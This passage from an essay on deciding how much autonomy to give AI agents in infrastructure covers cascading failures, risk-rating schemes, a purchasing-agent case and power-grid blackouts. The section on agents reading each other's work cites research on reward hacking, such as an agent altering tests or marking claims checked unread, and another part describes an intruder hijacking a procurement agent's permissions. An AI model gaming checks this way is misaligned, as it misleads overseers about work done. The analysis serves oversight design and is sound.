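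With an average of four links, these thresholds are 0.25 and 0.61. A single network keeps a main cluster until it has lost 75% of its members. The interdependent pair collapses completely once about 39% of the stations are gone, even though nobody damaged a single computer directly. Solving the two equations for four links gives these results:

| Stations knocked out at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
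|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 76% | 0% | 0% |

The pair also fails with much less warning than the single network, which shrinks gradually. At 20% damage, the pair looks almost as sturdy, and at 38%, more than a third of it still works, but slightly more damage destroys all of it. An operator who judged a pair of networks by how well they had coped with small faults would therefore be too confident.

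Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) replied in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* that failures in real infrastructure don't spread like this, and that the simple model leaves out the benefits of connecting networks. When a station fails, electricity shifts to other lines and may overload them, but it doesn't stop at neighbouring stations merely because that one failed. A communication network lets operators see the overload and reduce the flow before more lines fail.

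Korkali and colleagues compared the simple model with three more detailed models of a power grid coupled to a communication network. In all but the most extreme case, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable. They conclude that connecting networks can make them more robust if their abilities complement each other and failures have limited ways to spread between them.

This reply seems right about power grids, and it changes the practical advice. On Korkali and colleagues' account, an operator should keep a link that helps people control the system, and make sure that the system can manage without it for a while. If every connection were dangerous, the operator should instead cut as many as possible. A station that keeps its last safe setting when its computer fails gains from the link and loses little when the link breaks. Cloudflare's traffic software was closer to the pessimistic model,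 because it crashed when its list was faulty.

### When agents read each other's work

AI agents can also pass behaviour on to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) studies agents that cheat to get a good score instead of doing the task properly, such as a programming agent that alters the test its program is supposed to pass. It reports 17 experiments, planned and registered in advance, with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

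A minor failure can spread without anyone intending it. For example, one agent in the benefits office might mark a claim as checked without opening the payslips and leave a case note showing how it did so. Another agent that uses old case notes as a model might then start skipping the payslips too.

How far such a shortcut would spread depends partly on how many agents read each other's work. Suppose three new agents read the work of each agent that takes the shortcut, and each reader has a 40% chance of copying it. Each case then leads to 1.2 new ones on average, so the shortcut tends to spread. With two readers, the average is 0.8, and the shortcut tends to die out. Real teams would be more complicated, because an agent may see the same shortcut several times.

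An operator should therefore record a link wherever one agent can read another's work, even if neither needs the other to run. When staff find faulty work, they should also remove it from the shared files so that no other agent uses it as an example.

### Tracing a function's dependencies

An operator can trace a function in four steps:

1. List what the function needs and what needs it, including suppliers, logins and outside systems it can write to.
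2. Let it inherit the highest criticality among the functions that rely on it.
3. Look for components, suppliers and AI models that supposedly separate systems share.
4. Add breaks, meaning safeguards that stop a fault from crossing a link, and test them.

Documents are a starting point for the first step, but they rarely list every dependency. AWS found during its October outage that data-warehouse customers in every region were unable to use one kind of login, because the software relied on a system in Northern Virginia. A more reliable method is to switch a component off, in a copy of the system if necessary, and see what else stops. Netflix has long done this with a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers. The operator should also feed in wrong data, since AWS's support centre was prepared for a system that didn't respond but not for one that responded incorrectly. To find precautionary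 shutdowns, the operator has to ask staff directly what they would turn off if they could no longer trust the component.

A system's rating is inherited by everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. Suppose an AI agent in the benefits office keeps the list of public holidays up to date by copying it from a government website, and the payment software uses that list to avoid days when banks are closed. The agent inherits the rating of payments because payments depend on the list and the list depends on the agent.

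| Function | Own criticality | Functions that rely on it | Inherited criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying benefits | High | None in the office | High |
| Keeping the holiday list | Low | Paying benefits; booking rooms | High |
| Signing staff in | Low | Paying benefits; most other work | High |
| Booking meeting rooms | Low | None | Low |

If the agent wrongly marks every weekday in December as a holiday, the software will postpone all of that month's payments until January. The holiday list therefore inherits a high rating for acting wrongly. Its rating for an outage stays low, because the office can use the existing list for months if the agent stops. Without separate ratings, the office might spend its money on a spare agent that would copy the same wrong dates.

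Applied without limit, this rule would rate almost everything high, because nearly every function needs electricity and somewhere to sign in. The ratings would then not help anyone decide how much autonomy to allow. So a function should inherit a rating only if its failure could reach a core system before people notice and switch to something else. For example, a one-hour sign-in failure is only an inconvenience if the office can pay claimants from a printed list for two days.

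Sharing a component can also make a backup much less useful. If two systems each fail on one day in 100 and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Engineers often estimate the share of failures that come from a common cause. If that share is a tenth, the two systems fail together about 11 times as often, or roughly once in 925 days. Similarly, if one agent checks another's work and both use the same AI model, they may misread the same payslip in the same way, so the second check adds little.

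The six incidents suggest several ways to stop a minor failure from spreading. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since said it will release such files in stages. AWS is adding a limit on how much equipment its health checks can take out of service. Separate logins for agents would limit what they can reach. A firm separation between Colonial's office and control networks might have let the company keep pumping.

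Breaks also have drawbacks. Releasing a security update in stages leaves the last computers to receive it exposed to new attacks for longer, and a spending limit will sometimes block a legitimate order. An operator should put the strongest breaks where a low-rated function feeds a high-rated one, because people are least careful there.

In the benefits office, the payment software could keep using the last approved holiday list if a new one changes more than two dates, until a staff member approves the new list. A badly wrong list would no longer reach the payments, and the worst remaining error would move some of them by a day or two. Once the software has rejected faulty lists planted in a copy of the system, the office can lower the agent's inherited rating. The check now inherits the high rating, but it only compares two short lists of dates, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly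 than they could test the agent.

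## Turning the ratings into a permitted level

The operator has now rated how critical each function is, whether people can undo its failures, how much autonomy the AI would have and what it could reach. In the last step, the operator uses these ratings to assign a tier, which is the highest level of autonomy it permits for that function. Several governments and researchers have published schemes for combining such ratings. Most set how carefully people must check an AI system, and few limit what it may do alone.

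### The US military's software matrix

Safety engineers usually combine how severe an accident would be with how likely it is. For software, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) replaces likelihood with the software's degree of control. Most programs serve a single application, so engineers have no record of past failures from which to estimate likelihood.

An accident is *catastrophic* if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. It is *critical* if it could put three people in hospital, cause significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost at least $1 million. *Marginal* accidents cost at least $100,000 or a day off work, and *negligible* ones cost less. The standard crosses these four grades with five categories of control:

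| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hazardous equipment, with no chance to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: gives commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent protections | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
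| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The number in each cell determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software. At 1 they analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At 2 they can leave out the code, and at 3 the design as well. At 4 they only need to run safety tests, and at 5 they don't need to do any of these checks.

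The categories are useful because they depend on whether there is time to intervene. A program that opens a valve is semi-autonomous if a pressure switch can close the valve before the tank bursts, and autonomous otherwise.

But the matrix doesn't prohibit any software. Even software that could kill people, and that nobody could stop, is rated 1 and may run once engineers have checked it. If they skip the checks, the program manager must record the risk as high, then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the system's users must agree to that acceptance, which makes somebody answerable for the risk but doesn't make the software safer.

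The checks also suit AI badly, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to work out from its code.

In the same standard, the Department of Defense also ranks safeguards by how well they work. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and finally training and procedures. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the department advises against relying on training and procedures alone. Telling an employee to approve whatever an agent proposes is a procedure, so it is among the weakest safeguards on this ranking.

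### Canada's impact levels

Canada comes closer to a rule about permission. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or supports decisions about people's rights, benefits and permits. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to departments that make up about 97 federal institutions, with exceptions such as the tax agency. The directive's 2024 text has four levels:

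| Level | Impact | Usual consequences | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | The system |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | Only a person |

The Secretariat has since revised the directive. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes wording that keeps the distinction between Levels II and III and adds that people must be able to override the system at the two lower levels. The Secretariat planned to publish the new version in late spring 2025, according to its page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Secretariat's guidance of May 2026 still makes the extent of human involvement depend on the level.

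Departments find their level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. A final risk score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

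Suppose a benefits office scores 90 of 169 risk points, or 53%. That puts its software at Level III, so a caseworker must make every final decision. If the office also earns 62 of the 77 safeguard points, a 15% deduction lowers its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the software at Level II and allows it to decide alone. With 61 safeguard points, the office would get no deduction, and caseworkers would still have to make the final decisions. The deduction has the same effect on any raw score from 86 to 99.

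Some of the safeguards, such as a process for challenging decisions, make errors easier to correct. Others, such as consultations and privacy reviews, are worthwhile but don't help anyone notice a wrong decision. So an office can be allowed to remove the human decision-maker partly because it adopted safeguards that don't do that person's job.

Reversibility also counts for less in the score than in the definitions. The 20 questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, are worth 52 points, while the questions about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and the best possible answers on everything else would score 31% and could decide alone at Level II. A real system is unlikely to be that extreme, but milder cases are easy to imagine.

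Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. An office with 90 points that answered "unknown" to questions worth six of them would score 84, or 49.7%, and drop to Level II. Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes instead put an unknown tool in the highest class. The Canadian rule is defensible early in a project, because nobody can know all the answers yet and departments have to complete the questionnaire again before launch. In that final version, though, the rule rewards an office for not finding out how long its mistakes last.

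### Schemes written for AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies in May 2026, is more cautious. It tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should give advance approval for high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent.

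This is sound advice, but the agencies don't define "high impact" or explain how to combine the three ratings, so two companies could follow the guidance and permit quite different things. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, which is weak protection if the agents use the same AI model.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data in advance and naming the points where a person must give approval, such as before an irreversible action. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation set its own thresholds.

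The main attraction of *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is its exact thresholds. Users score an agent from 1 to 3 on each of 12 points, including autonomy, reversibility, the sensitivity of its data and how many people it could harm. ARC then assigns the agent one of three grades, which determines the controls. Agents in the top grade need outside validation and continuous monitoring, and may need the board's approval. ARC scores autonomy as a risk but doesn't limit it.

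ARC calculates an average score, but in effect an agent's worst score determines its grade. An agent gets the lowest grade only if it scores 1 on everything. A single 2 is enough for the middle grade, and a single 3 is enough for the top one.

The worst of 12 scores is often bad. If each score had an independent 10% chance of being a 3, 72% of agents (1 − 0.9¹²) would get the top grade. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues rate, four get the top grade and three get the middle one. Those three include a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept.

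A single misjudged score can also change the result. Liu and colleagues give their example purchasing agent a 1 for the actions it may take, but their scoring guide gives 1 to agents that only read or advise and 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the agent from the middle grade to the top. They acknowledge that users will interpret the scale differently.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst

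Suppose an operator rates four functions from 1 (low) to 4 (high) on both criticality and irreversibility, then tries three ways of combining the two ratings.

| Function | Criticality | Irreversibility | Sum | Product | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently deleting old canteen menus | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rescheduling routine inspections | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Suspending a bank's transfers, which staff can resume at once | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
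| Releasing a bank's largest transfers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Each method of combining the ratings gives very different functions the same score. Adding the ratings scores deleting menus the same as suspending transfers. Multiplying them gives the first three functions the same score. Taking the worst rating scores deleting menus the same as the bank's largest transfers.

Multiplying works for real quantities, such as the chance of an accident and its cost in euros, but not for ranks, because a criticality of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a criticality of 2. Manufacturers had this problem with a method that multiplies three scores from 1 to 10, for a fault's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A deadly fault scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a nuisance scored 4, 4 and 4 gets 64 and so looks more urgent. In 2019 the American and German car industries' associations replaced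 the multiplication with a lookup table.

A lookup table sets a permitted level for each combination of ratings, so people who disagree can argue about a particular cell. But in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that tables of severity and probability can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe accidents are rarer than mild ones, as they often are, decisions based on such a table can be worse than random.

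The US military's table for hardware has this problem. It classes any chance from one in a million to one in 1,000 as "remote". It rates a remote catastrophic accident as a "serious" risk and a remote critical one as a "medium" risk.

| | Loss | Chance | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident A | $10 million | 2 in a million | $20 | Serious |
| Accident B | $9 million | 1 in 2,000 | $4,500 | Medium |

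Accident B has 225 times the expected loss but the lower rating, so a manager who used the table to decide where to spend money would start with the wrong accident.

A table for autonomy can avoid part of this problem by leaving out probability, but nearly equal losses, such as €99,000 and €101,000, can still fall into different rows. So an operator should use the table only to decide what an agent may do, and use estimates of expected loss to decide which safeguards are worth buying.

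### A decision table

The table below shows one way to combine the ratings. Its levels are Feng and colleagues' five user roles: operator (1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) and observer (5). Its columns describe the consequences of a wrong action.

| Criticality | Restorable before serious harm | Compensable at a limited cost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5, with a spending cap | 5, with a daily limit on actions |
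| Moderate | 5, with an independent check that can stop the action | 4 | 4 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 2, and a person takes the final step |

For a power company, "low" could mean no injuries and a loss below €100,000. "High" could mean a death, a long blackout for thousands of people, or a loss of at least €10 million. Other organisations would need their own definitions. A benefits office, for example, could count the households that lose their income.

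The entries are judgements, and no experiment has shown that they are the best ones. The bottom right cell is the strictest because neither money nor later correction can make up for the error. It permits level 2, where the person has worked on the case and so is more likely to notice a problem than an approver who sees only a summary. The low row permits level 5 throughout because irreversibility matters little when the harm is small. The daily limit is there because an agent that repeats a small error thousands of times can still do a lot of damage.

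Level 3 doesn't appear, because someone who has told the agent their preferences has not necessarily seen what it is about to do.

Four rules go with the table:

1. If a rating is unknown, use the worst one until somebody has tested it.
2. Look up each way the function could do harm separately, and permit only the lowest level that results.
3. Let a safeguard improve a rating only if it works without the agent's cooperation and somebody has tested it.
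4. Permit level 4 only if the reviewers have enough time and catch enough planted errors. Otherwise permit level 2.

The second rule resembles ARC's, but it takes the worst of a few actual harms rather than the worst of 12 characteristics. The third rule lets the operator address each harm.

If the table permits only level 4 or 2 for a function that can't wait for a person, the operator should leave that function to a conventional device, such as a protective relay. An AI system can still suggest the relay's settings to an engineer.

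### An agent that orders spare parts

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI agent to keep its warehouses stocked. The agent would read stock levels and maintenance plans, choose suppliers and order anything from fuses to transformers. It would use a buyer's login, which also gives access to the maintenance system. From that system, a user can reach computers that change the settings of substation equipment.

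This function could do harm in three ways.

**It could fail to order a part.** Repairing the grid after a storm depends on spare parts, so the function would normally get the same high criticality rating as the repairs. But the operator already has a simple program, without AI, that warns the warehouse manager every night if an essential part is running low, and the manager can then order it by phone. With this check, a missed order has low criticality and is restorable, so the table permits level 5.

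**It could order the wrong part.** The agent might spend €12 million on three transformers with the wrong voltage. The supplier builds them to order and won't take them back. Nothing limits the loss, so this harm rates high and falls in the "neither" column. The table permits level 2.

**It could let an intruder in.** The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and so gains the agent's broad permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have taken these actions. At the grid operator, the same attacker could go on to the substations. This harm also rates high and has neither remedy, so the table permits level 2.

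The lowest of the three results is 2. The agent can help to prepare orders, but a buyer has to place them.

The operator considers three safeguards:

- *A spending cap.* The purchasing software refuses any order from the agent above €5,000, and any that would take its spending above €40,000 in a calendar month. An accountant checks the orders once a month. A run of bad orders could straddle two calendar months before the accountant sees it, so the most the operator could lose is €80,000.
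- *A cancellation window.* The purchasing software holds each order for two working days before sending it, and a buyer reads the list every weekday at nine. If the agent places an order at five past nine on a Friday, the buyer sees it on Monday and has until Tuesday to cancel. With a 24-hour hold, the order would have gone out on Saturday.
- *A separate network.* The agent runs on computers that have no connection to the maintenance or control systems. It gets its own login, which can only read a copy of the stock list and submit orders.

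| Safeguards | Worst remaining harm | Rating | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An intruder reaches the substations | High, neither | 2 |
| Cap, window or both | An intruder reaches the substations | High, neither | 2 |
| Separate network | €12 million of useless transformers | High, neither | 2 |
| Separate network and window | The same order, which the buyer has time to cancel | High, restorable | 4 |
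| Separate network and cap | €80,000 of wrong parts | Low, compensable | 5 |
| All three | €80,000 of wrong parts, which the buyer has time to cancel | Low, restorable | 5 |

Neither the spending cap nor the separate network achieves anything by itself, but together they raise the permitted level from 2 to 5. The cap alone wouldn't stop an intruder, who can reach a substation without buying anything.

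The two-day window gives the buyer time to cancel a bad order, but the buyer may not notice it, and if the buyer is ill, the order goes out anyway. For the €12 million order, the table therefore requires level 4, where nothing happens until somebody approves. Once the operator has the cap and the separate network, the window doesn't change the level. It would still prevent some small losses, but it would delay every order by two days, so the operator might reasonably leave it out.

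The cap also splits the function in two. The agent can place small orders alone, but orders above €5,000 become a separate function at level 4, with a window and a buyer who approves each one. The monthly limit is necessary because an agent that can't place one large order may place many small ones instead. Both limits have to be in the purchasing software because, under the third rule, instructions to the agent don't count as limits.

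The published schemes would treat this agent differently. Canada's directive wouldn't cover it, because it makes no decisions about a federal department's clients. Under the US military's matrix, the agent could need the most thorough checks if it had a route to the substations. On a separate network, it would arguably have no safety impact and need no checks, even without a spending cap. Under ARC, it would probably get the top grade with or without the cap, because it deals with outside suppliers and their systems.

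### What a low level costs

The main objection to a table like this is that withholding autonomy also leads to financial losses and deaths. The table covers only the harm an agent might do, but the people and machines the agent would replace make mistakes too. The harm from withholding autonomy is also harder to see, because nobody investigates whether an agent would have shortened a blackout, as they would if an agent had caused it.

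The objection is often correct about money. Suppose the agent places 2,000 small orders a year at an average of €200, and 1% of them are a complete waste. A buyer who had to approve each order, and who performed as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with their best screen, would stop about 15 of the 20 bad orders but also refuse about 280 good ones.

| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Saved by stopping bad orders | €3,000 |
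| Buyer's time, at five minutes an order and €40 an hour | €6,700 |
| Reissuing good orders, at €10 each | €2,800 |
| **Net cost of approval** | **€6,500** |

Approval would cost about three times as much as it saved. Approval fatigue could also make the buyer less careful with the orders that matter.

For large orders the result is the opposite. Suppose there are 50 a year, averaging €300,000 each, and one is a complete waste. The same buyer would save about €227,000 a year on average. Even if each review took two hours, the buyer's time would cost only €4,000 a year. The buyer would also refuse about seven good orders, and each refusal would have to cost over €30,000 to cancel out the benefit. That could happen if a refusal left a damaged substation without a transformer, so the operator needs a quick way to appeal refusals.

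Lives are harder to weigh, because a delay can kill just as an error can. In 2000 Valenzuela and colleagues reported on casinos where security guards used automated defibrillators, which analyse the heartbeat and tell the guard whether to give a shock. Among patients whose collapse somebody saw, 74% survived if they got the first shock within three minutes, compared with 49% if it came later. Requiring a doctor to approve every shock would have caused deaths by delaying treatment.

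The decision table would allow this defibrillator, because it is a conventional device with one narrow job that engineers can test exhaustively. If an AI system recognised dangerous heartbeats better than any conventional device, the table would still keep it from acting alone at first, and some patients would die who could have lived. A hospital should estimate how many before it refuses to let the system act alone.

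Liu and colleagues address a similar objection to ARC. They mention that Britain's National Health Service introduced software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, despite the software's high-risk features, and they credit it with large gains in efficiency. They reply that strict grading encourages better products in the long run because developers build in safeguards early. This may be true, but they give no evidence for it, and it doesn't help anyone who goes without a useful system in the meantime.

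It is better to allow exceptions and make somebody responsible for them. An operator can run the AI alongside the present method without letting it act, and compare the errors of the two. If the AI does clearly better and no safeguard can improve its rating, a senior manager can permit a higher level for a fixed period, recording the expected benefit and the harm the organisation is accepting. The more serious the possible harm, the more senior that person should be. In Canada, the head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

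## Power grids

Long before AI existed, engineers let machines run parts of the electricity grid alone and left the slower work to people. They did this because a short circuit can wreck equipment faster than a person can read an alarm, and supply has to match demand from second to second.

### Functions by time scale

| Function | Time available | What it involves | Who or what acts today |
|---|---|---|---|
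| Protection | About a tenth of a second | Disconnecting a faulty line or machine | Relays |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Adjusting generation as demand changes | Controllers at power stations and batteries |
| Dispatch | About five minutes | Setting how much each station produces | Optimisation software, with operators watching |
| Scheduling | A day | Choosing which stations will run tomorrow | Planners and software |
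| Maintenance | Months | Choosing what to inspect, repair or replace | Engineers |
| Restart after a blackout | Hours to days | Rebuilding the grid piece by piece | Operators and station crews |

Nobody approves what a relay or a frequency controller does, so both would be at level 5 if they were AI agents. But they follow short formulas. One common type of relay measures the current *I* in a line and disconnects the line after

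*t* = 0.14*m* / ((*I*/*I*ₛ)^0.02 − 1)

seconds. An engineer chooses *I*ₛ, the current above which the relay starts timing, and *m*, which lengthens or shortens the wait. If *m* is 0.1, the relay takes one second at twice the chosen current and 0.3 seconds at ten times that current. A technician can feed in a known current and time the response.

Frequency controllers are about as simple. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). On a typical setting, the controller would take a power station from zero to full output if the frequency fell 4%. A drop to 49.8 hertz is 0.4%, so a 600-megawatt station adds a tenth of its capacity, or 60 megawatts.

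A technician can test a relay across every current it might encounter, but a learned model may read thousands of measurements, and nobody can test more than a tiny share of their combinations. A language model is also too slow for a relay's work, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so it may respond differently to the same readings. Installing one model at a thousand substations would create a risk of common-mode failure. These problems count against treating an AI system as just one more machine like the relay, as a supporter of the infrastructure-first answer might.

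### What AI does on grids now

Most AI used on power grids forecasts, searches or advises. Britain's system operator uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose model uses satellite images of clouds. The forecasting is automatic, but people and conventional software decide how to use the forecasts. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that gives grid operators recommendations "during critical moments". This use falls between levels 1 and 3, depending on how much of the plan the software draws up.

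In 2025, California's grid operator began piloting Genie, a language-model tool from the software company OATI that searches and analyses reports of equipment outages. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has developed a tool that proposes several ways to reroute power the next day and leaves the choice to its staff. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that Con Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for tasks including customer service and inspections. The state's regulator opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI in September 2026.

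Trading is more autonomous. Tesla's Autobidder software has sold power from the Hornsdale battery in South Australia without a person approving each bid, which is level 5. A bad bid mainly costs the battery's owner money, and the market operator's software selects the bids to accept.

None of these tools switches high-voltage equipment on its own. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the US national laboratory NLR, includes real-time operation among the things generative AI could help with in the future.

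### Agents that run a simulated grid

RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has tested a more ambitious use of AI in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that began in 2019. Entrants train an agent to run a simulated grid, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. The agent can act every five simulated minutes. A line that stays overloaded disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The run ends if the grid collapses.

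One of the two 2020 competitions had two tracks. The first included an opponent that cut lines without warning, and the second varied the share of wind and solar power. An agent that did nothing scored 0. To score 100, an agent had to finish every scenario with low energy losses. A team from Baidu won both tracks, with about 59 points on the first and 26 on the second. Most of the leading agents left the grid alone until a line was close to its limit, then tried possible actions in the simulator before choosing one.

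The 2021 competition also let agents warn a human operator when they expected trouble in a particular area, but each agent could give only a limited number of warnings. For an operator setting a tier, this ability may matter more than a slightly higher score, because a person can step in only if they see the agent's failures coming.

In 2022 the winning entry, by Dorfer and colleagues, used a method related to the game-playing program AlphaZero. In their tests it cut *redispatch* by 60% on average. Redispatch is the costly practice of ordering power stations to change their output to relieve overloaded lines. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) turned RTE's simulator into a standard benchmark, and grid operators helped design its tasks.

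These results are good evidence that AI can find useful switching plans that people would miss, but much weaker evidence for letting it carry them out. The simulator calculates a settled state of the grid every five minutes, while the 2025 collapse in Spain and Portugal took less than 90 seconds, so an agent could get a perfect score in the competition without facing an event of that kind.

### What security agencies and regulators want

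The most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner security agencies published in December 2025. It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Operators typically use predictive models near the machinery, for example to spot odd sensor readings, and language models in business offices, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

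The agencies' view that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions rests on reliability. A model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and an operator who believes it may leave equipment in a dangerous state. They are also wary of other kinds of AI in direct control, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian agencies named first on the guidance, and their co-authors give operators several more specific pieces of advice:

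- Check whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, for reasons of both safety and speed.
- Set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control.
- Send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in.
- Keep staff in practice at running the plant without it.

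This advice is not legally binding, and "limit" is open to interpretation. But it fits the evidence from grids well, especially the fallback to conventional automation, which engineers can test in advance.

American grid regulators have so far concentrated on AI as a consumer of electricity. Patel (2026) reported in July, in *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to draft mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads. NERC and the regional operator PJM submitted separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). A data centre that suddenly disconnects can disturb a grid, but such rules don't address what an AI system may do in a control room.

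NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the Department of Energy, discuss AI as a tool mainly in terms of its possible benefits for reliability. The body that oversees reliability in Texas has since added AI to its list of risks, according to RTO Insider (2025). An older NERC standard probably restricts autonomy more than either document, because it requires certified people to staff the main real-time control positions, though it doesn't require them to approve each action. NERC's cybersecurity standards may also have a gap. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without triggering the utility's usual review of changes.

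### Ohio, 2003: an hour that nobody used

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio.

Shortly after 2:14 pm, the company's alarm software stopped working without any sign of a fault. The screens stayed on, and operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Technicians restarted the computers but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Meanwhile, the regional coordinator's monitoring program wasn't working either, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

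Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned about odd readings, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no sign of them on their screens. They began to realise at about 3:42 that their computers were at fault, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms had failed. A fourth line disconnected at 4:06, and the cascade was essentially over by 4:13.

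The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the blackout. Operators had plenty of time to act in the hour after the first line failed, but they didn't know they needed to. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rotating power cuts for more than a week.

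An AI system that watches the grid could fail in the same way. If it summarises 400 alarms as "no urgent problems" when one of them is urgent, the operator may not realise that anything is wrong. The operator can reduce this danger by sending a test alarm through the system every few minutes and having a separate, simple program raise an alert if the test alarm doesn't arrive.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a minute that nobody could use

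During the blackout of 28 April 2025, people were watching the grid closely but had almost no time to act. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure in the lines. Operators control it with *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. In Spain, this equipment included many generators as well as *shunt reactors*, large coils that staff switch on and off.

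In the half hour before the blackout, operators in Spain and France calmed two episodes in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Their measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
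| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begins to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. The grid lost synchronism 79 seconds after the voltage first began to rise, and only 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E found that staff could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch each reactor by hand. An approval step would have failed the intervention-window test here, however alert the approver was.

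The panel named several other causes. Spanish rules had wind and solar plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than required. Spain also let its grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, but some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage, and the protection at some plants disconnected them before the voltage got that high. As a result, many small automatic devices, each protecting its own plant, together helped to bring down the grid. Fixed rules are easy to test on one device at a time, but such tests don't show how thousands of devices will act together.

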